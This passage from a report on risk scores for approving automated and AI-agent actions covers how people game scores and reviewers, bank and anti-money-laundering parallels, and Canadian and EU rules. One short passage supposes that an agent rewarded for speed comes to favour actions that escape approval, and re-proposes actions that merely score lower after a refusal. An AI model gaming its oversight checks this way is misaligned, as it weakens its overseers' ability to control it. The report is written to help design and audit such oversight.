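Random sampling is slow at finding rare types of action. If 20 of 10,000 changes to supplier records concern bank accounts, a sample of 300 has only a 45% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the company would have to review about 1,500, which takes 75 hours at three minutes each. Sampling from each group that is separate in the raw log but not in the score is much faster. If supplier records have 40 fields, reviewing one change to each field takes two hours and is certain to include a bank account change.

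Only one bank change in 50 is wrong in this example, so the one that the person doing the sampling examines will most likely be correct, and she will pass it if she only checks for errors. She must also ask what would have happened if the number had been wrong. For that she needs the original request and some knowledge of what the record is for, as well as S, A and P. Some harms take time to appear, so part of the sample should be actions from a month or two earlier, so that the next payment has already gone out.

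## How scores and reviewers are gamed

The change to the supplier's bank account scored too low because nobody had thought of the attribute it needed. People can also lower a score deliberately. Suppose a sales team has an agent that updates a customer table all day. The table is labelled "confidential", so each write scores 10 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 30 and waits for approval. The team changes the label to "internal". Each write now scores 20 and runs at once, although the table contains the same data.

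*Gaming* means changing what a score or a reviewer measures to get a better result without reducing the real risk. If the team had moved the confidential fields to a table that the agent can't open, its writes would also have scored 20, but the agent could no longer have corrupted those fields by mistake. A published score should encourage that change. The same drop in the score can happen in four ways.

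| What happened | Score | Real risk | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team relabels the table to avoid approval | 30 to 20 | Unchanged | Gaming |
| The team moves the confidential fields elsewhere | 30 to 20 | Lower | Risk reduction |
| The team corrects a label that was too strict | 30 to 20 | Unchanged, and always low | Correction |
| Somebody picks the wrong label by accident | 30 to 20 | Unchanged | Honest error |

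The log shows S falling from 2 to 1 every time. An auditor can recognise the risk reduction and the correction by looking at the fields, but gaming and honest error leave the same wrong label on the same data, so she needs many cases to tell them apart. Honest errors go in both directions, as the changes in repeated CVSS ratings did. If nearly all of a team's wrong labels let it avoid an approval, the team is probably gaming the score.

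### When faking is worth the trouble

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates highly with a child's success at school, so in theory a school could use it to choose among applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This breaks no rule, and the paper defines gaming as using only methods that are not dishonest. This report also counts fraud as gaming, because a false label does the same damage to a score whether or not anyone was dishonest.

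Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their attributes. Contestant knows the rule and can change his attributes, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains him 2. He makes the change if it costs less than that. Jury wants her decisions to be correct for his original attributes.

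Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family will then buy up to 50 books to get in. If the school requires 150, families that started with more than 100 will buy any they still need, and the others won't find it worthwhile. The school admits the right children, but a family with 120 books has to buy 30 that it doesn't want. A stricter threshold can therefore restore accuracy while burdening people who deserved to pass anyway.

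Jury can also choose different weights. When each attribute has a fixed cost per unit, the model's best rule is a weighted sum with weights proportional to those costs, however well each attribute predicts the outcome. This exact result assumes that whatever Contestant saves by lowering one attribute can go towards raising another. The general advice to give more weight to attributes that are costly to change is more robust, because an attribute that people can change for free stops being informative once they know it counts.

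Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviewing places, half of them spam. They treated the number of words as easy to change, because a spammer can freely write a longer or shorter message. They treated links and phone numbers as ten times as hard to change, because spam without them no longer serves its purpose. The resulting classifier was more accurate than a standard one even with a small amount of gaming, and even when the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong. A mixture of the two classifiers often gave the best trade-off, presumably because attributes that are easy to change still contain some information. However, the team simulated the gaming by calculating how a spammer would respond, so the experiment shows only that the method works against spammers who behave as the model assumes.

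When the cost function doesn't have this simple form, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule can be infeasible for large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding a rule that no small change would improve. For a score with three attributes, though, the designer's main difficulty is finding out how hard each attribute is to fake.

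In the example score, the data label is the easiest attribute to fake, because changing it takes a few clicks. The type of action is harder to fake, since an agent whose task is to send a file has to send it, just as the spammer has to include the link. That is a reason to give S, the data sensitivity, the least weight of the three. But S also largely determines how bad a leak would be, and without it, sending a public brochure would score the same as sending a customer list.

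### What a check adds to the price

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) proposes keeping the attribute and checking it. Unlike Hardt's model, its model distinguishes honest improvement from faking. In its example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate his income at a cost of 0.3, or overstate his assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught costs him 2, counting both the lost loan and the penalty. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, inflating income costs 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4 on average and overstating assets costs 0.3, so he overstates his assets. If it detects 40%, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so he earns the credential instead.

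In general, gaming doesn't pay when

cost of faking + *p* × Δ ≥ the smaller of the cost of real improvement and the benefit of passing,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught and Δ is what the person then loses. In the loan example, a *p* of 20% would be just enough.

The same formula applies to the sales team. Suppose it spends 80 hours a year waiting for approvals, relabelling takes 1 hour, and moving the confidential fields takes 24. If an auditor catches the false label, the team loses the 80 hours it hoped to save and spends another 20 on a review, so Δ is 100. Relabelling stops being attractive when 1 + 100*p* ≥ 24, which means the chance of being caught, *p*, must be at least 23%. If moving the fields took 200 hours, the team's best honest option would be to wait for the approvals, and *p* would have to reach 79%. If engineers built a tool that moved the fields in 6 hours, *p*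 would only have to reach 5%, so making the honest fix easier can replace much of the auditing.

The formula assumes that people know the detection rate and base their decisions on it, which a sales team with a deadline may not do. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive their results mathematically and don't test them on real applicants. Banking has decades of experience with people who respond to a published threshold.

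### Cash above $10,000

US banks report customers' transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) under both a rule and a standard. The rule requires a bank to file a *currency transaction report* when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in one day, whether or not anyone finds them odd. The standard requires a *suspicious activity report* when someone at the bank judges that a transaction may be connected with crime.

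People can easily game the rule by dividing a large deposit into several smaller ones. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add related transactions together, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors. These daily totals can't catch every pattern, so banks must also judge whether transactions appear designed to stay below the limit and, if so, file a suspicious activity report.

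That judgement takes up much of the system's capacity. *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the reporting law, lists transactions below the $10,000 threshold among the most common reasons for suspicious activity reports. Many of these transactions are presumably innocent. A restaurant that deposits $9,000 after a good weekend looks much like someone avoiding a report.

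Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the incentive to stay under it. In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses, such as check cashers, in 30 ZIP codes of California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. A federal court temporarily blocked the order, and ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) describes a replacement that September with a $1,000 threshold. The latest version took effect on 3 September 2026 and covers parts of Texas and New Mexico. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* notes that FinCEN already encourages voluntary reports on transactions that people seem to have split to stay below $1,000.

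### Reporting on suspicion

A bank that uses judgement to decide what to report can protect itself from fines by reporting too much. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006), banks monitor transactions, report suspicious ones, and pay a fine if they fail to report money laundering. When the fines are too high, banks also report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the reports that matter.

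In a simplified model, a bank files a report when the expected fine for not filing exceeds the cost of filing. Let *q* be the probability that a transaction is money laundering, *F* the fine for missing it and *c* the cost of a report. The bank files when *q* × *F* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / *F*. If a report costs $100 and the fine is $10,000, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being money laundering. Raising the fine to $1 million lowers that threshold to 0.01%.

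Suppose investigators can follow up 100 of the bank's reports, chosen at random. With the lower fine, they receive 1,000 reports, 50 of them about real launderers, and find about five launderers. With the higher fine, they receive 20,000 reports and will probably find none, even though 60 of the reports are about real launderers, ten more than with the lower fine.

Here the reviewer does the gaming. The bank files reports to satisfy whoever will later judge its work, though its customers have not altered their deposits. An engineer who sends every doubtful agent action to a committee protects herself in the same way.

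Takáts found the available evidence consistent with his model, but an Italian study suggests that pressure on a reviewer can produce real effort as well as defensive paperwork. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections, with other banks as a control. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The effects of inspections and fines may differ partly because inspectors can look at how a bank reached its decisions, whereas a fine for a missed case depends only on how the case turned out.

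FinCEN received 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.7 million in fiscal 2024, when it also received 20.5 million cash reports. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a law firm's summary of FinCEN's next annual report, gives 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for fiscal 2025.

How much investigators use these reports depends on what counts as use. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. By contrast, Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that nearly 80% of criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a main subject with a suspicious activity report on file, and 66.8% had a main subject with a cash report on file. But a report about someone needn't have helped to catch him, and many business owners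 who have done nothing wrong also appear in the files. According to the Cato Institute (2026), suspicious activity reports started only 11.7% of IRS investigations, and cash reports 9.2%.

The excess of reports described in the "crying wolf" argument is a serious problem for an investigator who reads them to find new suspects, but a much smaller one for an investigator who already has a suspect and searches for his name. Suspicious activity reports started somewhat more investigations than cash reports did, although FinCEN receives over four times as many cash reports. This favours the standard over the rule, but only as a source of leads for one agency.

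American regulators are now reconsidering both. Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance* describes a FinCEN proposal of April 2026 under which examiners should not substitute their subjective judgement for a bank's reasonable, risk-based programme. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* adds that an effective programme would not have to prevent every minor misuse. If banks believed this, they would have less reason to file defensively. But weaker penalties may also weaken control. When the Federal Reserve made its own proposal in July, its governor Michael Barr opposed it. Mondaq's *The Federal Reserve Proposes New Anti-Money Laundering Rules For Banks* quotes his concern that a "significant or systemic" standard might make it harder to establish that a bank's programme complies.

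The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972. GAO calculates that, adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. The argument against raising it is that the cash reports in IRS investigations had median amounts of only $12,000 to $12,543, so a threshold of $72,880 would have excluded most of them. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the department was working on higher thresholds that would also take into account how long a bank has known its customer. In the terms of Hardt and colleagues, the length of that relationship is a sensible attribute, because a customer cannot quickly acquire a long history with a bank.

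### Banks that rated their own loans

Bank capital rules provide a test of the common assumption that a simple, fixed rule is easier to game than a detailed one that adapts to each case. *Capital* is the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and regulators require more of it for riskier loans. Under the older approach, the regulator assigns a fixed risk weight to each category of loan. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and a formula converts that estimate into a weight. With a basic requirement of 8%, a €1 million loan needs €80,000 of capital at a weight of 100% and €40,000 at 50%. A lower estimate of risk therefore saves the bank money immediately.

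Germany introduced the model-based approach in stages, so some loans were under models while others still had fixed weights. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on individual loans to compare the two groups. An earlier version of the paper reports that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than the others, but significantly lower risk weights. It also reports that the banks' estimates were below actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. For a hypothetical group of loans with an estimated default rate of 1.5%, the actual rate would then be 2% to 2.5%, or a third to two thirds more defaults than the bank had planned for.

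Two findings suggest that honest error, such as failing to foresee a recession, doesn't fully explain the low estimates. The published paper reports that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it, and honest errors wouldn't be expected to vary with a bank's potential gain. The earlier version also found higher interest rates on the loans made under the models, so the banks seem to have priced in risk that their official estimates understated.

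The approach designed to follow risk more closely thus produced weights that were too low for riskier loans. This happened partly because the bank supplied the most important input itself, not just because the approach was complex. A supervisor can't easily prove that an estimated default rate of 1.5% should have been 2%. A fixed weight leaves less to misstate, because the bank can only argue about the loan's category.

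Fixed weights can also be gamed. If all loans in a category need the same capital, a bank can choose the riskier ones, which pay more interest, without misreporting anything. People can exploit a crude rule by picking bad cases within a category, and a detailed rule by misreporting the details. The German evidence shows that misreporting can be the worse problem, but that evidence comes from one country and one kind of loan regulation. Behn and colleagues conclude in a research brief that simpler and more transparent rules would serve financial stability better.

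Scores for agents contain both self-assessments and facts that an outsider can check. In the bank inventory formula from *Recursive Governance*, the business owner's rating of an agent's potential impact resembles a bank's estimate of its own risk, while an outsider can count the agent's tools. A designer who worries about gaming should therefore ask who supplies each input and whether anyone could show that it was wrong, before considering how many inputs there are.

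### Working on the reviewer

A requester can game case-by-case judgement by influencing who reviews the action, what the reviewer knows and what she stands to lose, even though there is no fixed threshold to stay below.

Descriptions are the easiest to influence. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved far more unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, even though nobody was trying to mislead them. A requester who writes the description can get a similar effect without lying, by leaving out an awkward fact. For this reason, Anthropic doesn't show its model reviewer the agent's explanations, though this means the reviewer may sometimes miss a good one.

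Teams that can choose their reviewer can exploit ordinary disagreement between reviewers. In the earlier invented example, Anna was lenient about emails and Ben about administrator rights, so a team will send its emails to Anna and its requests for administrator rights to Ben. The two are equally strict on average, so a manager who compared only their overall leniency would find no difference. Requesters can also gain by asking again. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of approving a doubtful request, a requester who may try three of them has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of approval. The simplest defences are to assign reviewers at random and to attach earlier refusals to any new request for the same thing.

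Pressure pushes reviewers towards whichever mistake has milder consequences for them. An approver in a software company usually hears about a needless refusal much sooner than about a harmful approval, so she has good reason to approve. A bank employee deciding whether to report a customer has the opposite incentive, because missing a criminal brings a fine, while an unnecessary report does the employee very little harm. Judgement therefore has no general tendency towards leniency or strictness.

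*Capture* happens more slowly. A reviewer who works with the same team for years may come to share its goals, depend on it for information or hope to join it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), reviewing model-based capital regulation, note that large banks often used their discretion over models to reduce capital requirements, and that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits that discretion. They also describe national regulators who weigh stability against the competitiveness of their own country's banks. People can also capture those who set a score's weights, by lobbying for a convenient weight, but others can see that weight in a published table and object to it, whereas a favour in a single approval leaves no such record.

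Gaming a score often leaves a statistical trace, such as a cluster of cases just below the threshold. If the share of writes that score 20 jumps in the month after a company publishes its threshold, and the tables have the same fields as before, somebody has probably been relabelling to get a lower score. Gaming a reviewer is harder to detect, because an approval won by a persuasive description or given by a friendly reviewer looks like any other. This makes it hard to tell which method suffers more from gaming, and better evidence of gamed scores is only weak evidence that scores are easier to game.

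### Keeping the formula secret

Hiding a scoring formula makes it harder to game, and Hardt and colleagues write that this is often given as a reason for secrecy, particularly in credit scoring. They doubt that secrecy works for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. A company's own teams are especially well placed to learn it, since a team whose agent makes dozens of requests a day will know within weeks which kinds need approval, even without trying to find out. Leaks also give an advantage to people with friends in the security department.

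Secrecy also harms honest people. The sales team can't decide to move its confidential fields if it doesn't know those fields are causing the delay. Mistakes in the formula also last longer, because fewer people can find them. If a company raised its approval threshold to 40, anyone with the published table could point out that agents may now read restricted records unchecked, whereas with a secret formula someone on the design team would have to notice.

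The case for secrecy is strongest when the people affected are outsiders with few attempts, and the useful attributes are easy to fake and nobody can check them. Some fraud detection meets these conditions, and Hardt and colleagues accept that good performance may require secrecy in certain cases. Approval of a company's own automated actions mostly doesn't, because insiders have many attempts and the company could check the attributes in its own systems.

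A company can also publish the formula but not the individual checks. US cash reporting works partly this way. The $10,000 threshold is public, but a bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about him. A company can announce that it audits a quarter of all label changes without saying which ones. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, knowing the detection rate in advance deters people.

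### Making gaming harder

The most direct remedy is to have somebody other than the requester record the attributes. If the legal department assigns data labels, the sales team can no longer lower S by itself. Self-completed questionnaires, which some governments use to rate automated systems, lack this protection. Agents shouldn't supply the attributes of their own actions either, even if nobody suspects them of gaming. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks quickly might come to favour actions that need no approval, because those were the ones that went through. When an agent proposes a new action after a refusal, the check should therefore establish whether that action would do less harm, not only whether it scores lower.

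Separate recording has drawbacks. The legal department may know less about the table than the sales team does, and the same managers can pressure it. Honest corrections also take longer, though a company can limit the delay by letting teams raise a label freely and requiring approval only to lower one. The example score could treat a lowered label as a privilege change, since it lets agents do more with the data without a check. If the change counts as access to a class of resources, relabelling the confidential table scores 10 × (2 + 1 + 2) = 50 and goes to an approver.

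Running totals address large actions that somebody has split into small ones. A single read of a confidential record scores 20, but the company could require approval once reads of such records pass 1,000 in a day. The company must then decide which actions to count together. A total for each agent misses work that several agents share, and a total for each database combines unrelated tasks. Banks have had the same problem when adding transactions together. GAO found that some were unsure how to apply the rules for doing so, and some law enforcement agencies told GAO that large combined reports on unrelated people were no use to them.

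Random audits work even where nobody can record the attribute independently, and randomly sampling low scores deters gaming as well as finding omissions. A 23% chance of getting caught would deter the sales team. If auditors recognise a false label 80% of the time, they have to check about 29% of changes, or 58 out of 200 a year, to reach that chance. If they also wrongly accuse one in twenty of the honest teams they check, up to three honest teams a year will have to defend themselves.

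Because of such false accusations, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that a company should audit just enough to deter gaming, not as much as it can afford. They also find that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with mild ones. Takáts's argument also implies that severe penalties can encourage over-labelling. If employees face dismissal for labelling a table too low and nothing for labelling it too high, they will label everything restricted, and approvers will spend their time reviewing harmless requests.

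A company can also reduce the benefit of gaming the score. The sales team relabels its table because approvals take up 80 hours of its time a year. If they took half an hour a year, spending an hour on a false label would not be worthwhile, even without audits. Extra logging for actions just below the threshold, which would otherwise run unchecked, also reduces the benefit. Faster approvals are harder to get right, because an approver can always save time by not reading the request.

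## What public rules require and who must give reasons

Suppose a government office uses software to help decide benefit claims, and the office turns down a claimant. She will want to know why, and an auditor or a court may later ask on her behalf. They could want any of three things. *Transparency of the formula* means that outsiders can read the attributes, weights and thresholds. *Explanation of one result* means that somebody tells her which facts about her case led to the outcome. *Responsibility* means that an identified person or body must answer for the outcome and can correct it.

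An organisation can publish its scoring rule, explain a result to the person affected, or take responsibility for the weights without doing the others. It could publish 10 × (S + A + P) but never tell a customer that it had classed his file as restricted, or explain his result to him but keep the weights secret. Even if it did both, every manager could still insist that somebody else chose the weights.

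| Who asks | What a published score lets them check | What a named reviewer lets them check |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Whether the recorded facts about her are right | Whether the reviewer will listen to a fact that has no field |
| Auditor | Every past result, by recomputing it | A sample of decisions, by comparing similar cases |
| Court | Whether the formula was lawful and the office applied it correctly | Whether the reviewer considered what the law told her to consider |

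Canada and the European Union have rules intended to secure some of these checks. The rules mostly concern decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or benefits. An agent that deletes its owner's database can do great damage without being covered by any of these rules.

### Canada's 106 questions

Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has required Canadian federal departments to complete a scored Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system. The directive applies to administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that only supply a score or a recommendation to an officer who makes the final decision.

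The department assesses its own system. The Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme, or someone else the department's head names, is responsible for completing the assessment and publishing the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures that reduce the risk. An earlier edition had 51 and 34. The Secretariat advises departments to answer with a team that knows the clients, the business process, the data and the system's design. Departments answer at the start of the design phase, and again before launch to check that the results fit the system they built.

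The risk questions add up to a raw impact score.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, 10 for consultations and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. These points aren't subtracted from the raw score one by one. Instead,

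current score = raw score, if mitigation is below 80% of its maximum,

current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation is 80% or more.

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

A hypothetical system that assesses benefit claims gets 12 points for the project, 8 for the system, 7 for the algorithm, 8 for the decision, 30 for impact and 30 for data, for a total of 95 out of 169. With 61 mitigation points, 79.2% of the maximum, it gets no deduction, and its score of 56.2% puts it at Level III. One more mitigation point brings it to 80.5% of the maximum, which earns a 15% deduction and lowers its total to 80.75, or 47.8%, putting it at Level II.

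The table shows what that point changes under the directive's 2023 text.

| Demand | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | A human makes it | A human makes it |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion |

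Other requirements grow with the level. From Level II up, the department must tell clients in plain language that it uses automation, and at least one qualified expert must review the system, or at least two at Level IV. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must give clients an explanation with any decision that denies them a benefit.

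The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and more detailed questions in the assessment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the human final decision at the two highest levels as part of the directive. It adds that an institution using AI agents needs a way to apply the directive's conditions to the agents' work. This may be hard, because an agent can effectively settle a claim through a series of small steps, such as choosing which documents to request, before any officer sees a "final decision".

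### What the sum allows

The 15% deduction makes some sense, because a system with good safeguards should do less harm. But in the example it also removes a different safeguard, because once the department earns the last point, perhaps by documenting one more consultation, it no longer needs a human to decide.

Because the score is a sum, low values can offset high ones. A system with the maximum points for impact and type of decision scores 60 points, or 35.5%, which puts it at Level II. It would need about 26 more points from the other four areas before a human had to make the final decision. Most such systems would probably get those points, since a system that can seriously harm someone usually also handles personal data. The US standard would not depend on points from other areas, because it takes the highest rating as the overall level.

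The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but for risk questions it means a team can lower its score by finding out less. If the team in the example couldn't answer risk questions worth 11 of its 95 points, the raw score would be 84, or 49.7%, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction. The second assessment before launch should answer many of these questions, but having to choose the highest-scoring option for risk questions until then would give the team a reason to answer them sooner.

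### What the published assessments show

One completed assessment covers an Employment Insurance model that identifies claims where a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can spend their time on others. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, under an older version of the questionnaire. That made it Level I, with no peer review and no notice to clients. According to the document, officers do recalculate if a client asks about her file, but a client who doesn't know that a model set her claim aside has little reason to ask.

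Level I may well be the right rating for this model, but if it isn't, the missing peer review matters a great deal. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), outside experts check the assessment and its supporting documents, which is a good way to find an answer that makes a system look safer than it is. But the department's own answers determine whether that check happens, so if they wrongly put a system at Level I, nobody has to review them. Like the banks that estimated the risk of their own loans, the department supplies the inputs and benefits from a low result.

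Publication is a second check, since anyone can read the results and object, but its value depends on what the questions cover. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the completed assessment of a Canadian tool that reads employee reviews, and found little discussion of why the tool might produce undesirable effects. The mitigation questions covered only whether the designers had documented processes for handling unexpected impacts, not the design details that could cause those impacts. An outsider could learn from such an answer that a process was documented, but not whether it works. The criticism predates the 2025 amendments, which added detail to the questions on systems, algorithms and impacts.

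World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports officials' accounts of assessments that varied in quality, including some early ones completed by IT departments. An IT department knows how the software works but may know little about how a delayed claim affects a family, and the impact area carries 52 points. *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, an internal review by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, found that departments didn't have to publish their peer reviews and that "meaningful explanation" was unclear. The 2023 text of the directive addressed both problems by requiring departments to publish the peer review or a summary and by specifying what an explanation must contain.

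A publication requirement also fails if the assessments never appear. In the directive's early days, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board. By August 2024, the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22, nearly half from the immigration department.

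In November 2025, the government released its first register of AI systems, which lists 409. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all of them in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The gap between the number of registered systems and the number of assessments doesn't mean that nearly 400 assessments are missing, because the two counts are more than a year apart and 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. Many of these translate, search or summarise text and probably decide nothing about a client. However, the register makes it hard to find the ones that do. Das and colleagues found that it contains little information about human discretion, staff training or uncertainty, and that 24.4% of entries don't specify their data practices. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in it. An outsider looking for missing assessments would need to know how much officers rely on each system,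 and the register leaves out that kind of information.

Anyone can look up the points in the Canadian score and recompute the level. The inputs are much less transparent than the formula, because an outsider can see the answer a department gave but usually not the evidence for it.

### Europe's list of uses

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems by category instead of by adding up a score. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as certain machines and medical devices. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

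In effect this is a hard rule based mainly on one attribute, the system's purpose. The invented system for benefit claims is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Additional safeguards don't change that, whereas in Canada one mitigation point could lower its level. The consequence also differs, because the Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, but doesn't generally require a human to make each final decision.

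A list of uses is easy to check and, as Schauer would expect, it covers too much. Software that sorts job applications into folders by file type has a use in employment, but it hardly threatens anyone's rights. Article 6(3) therefore provides a way out. A *provider*, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

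- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example the wording of a letter;
- it detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
- it only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

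The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. *Profiling* means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as work performance, reliability or economic situation. X0PA's matching scores for job candidates would most likely count as profiling if an employer used them in the EU, even though human recruiters make the selection. This limit is useful because it is much easier to establish whether a system rates people than whether its risk is "significant".

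Apart from that, Article 6(3) turns part of the rule back into a standard, and the provider is the first to apply it. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system and give the documentation to the authorities on request. The Act as passed in 2024 also required the provider to register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can reclassify the system, and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This resembles Canada's self-assessment, except that a European provider writes an argument while a Canadian department chooses answers. An argument can address facts that a questionnaire's writers did not foresee, but arguments are harder to compare across providers, and companies with good lawyers will write better ones.

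Guidelines would help with borderline cases. Article 6 required the European Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, but the Commission missed that deadline. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for products from 2 August 2028. Until then, a European who wants to challenge an automated score has to rely mainly on older law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

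### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

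The word "solely" seems to exempt both companies when one computes a score and an employee of the other reads it and decides. The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in case C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells that figure to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

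The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. One reason was that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her. The German court that referred the case had also found that banks refused almost all loan applicants with poor scores.

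This ruling matters for any organisation that adds a person after the scoring step and considers the decision human. Whether it is depends on how the person uses the score, and the Court set no percentage. Suppose 300 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off and the loan officer rejects 294 of them. She may be following the score, or she may have examined every file and agreed with the score 98% of the time. Her agreement rate doesn't show which she did, just as the approval rate for permission prompts doesn't show whether developers read them.

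The bank could test how much its officers rely on the score by giving several of them the same old files with the real score, a false one or none. If their verdicts change with the score, they rely on it heavily. If not, it has little influence and may not be worth paying for. Because the files are old, the false scores would not harm any applicants.

Canada avoids this problem at the first step, since its directive covers even a system that only gives an officer a score. The problem returns at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. An officer can technically meet that requirement by always accepting the system's recommendation, without contributing any judgement.

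### What an explanation has to contain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness insufficient in an automated assessment.

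According to the Court, the agency has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because she couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

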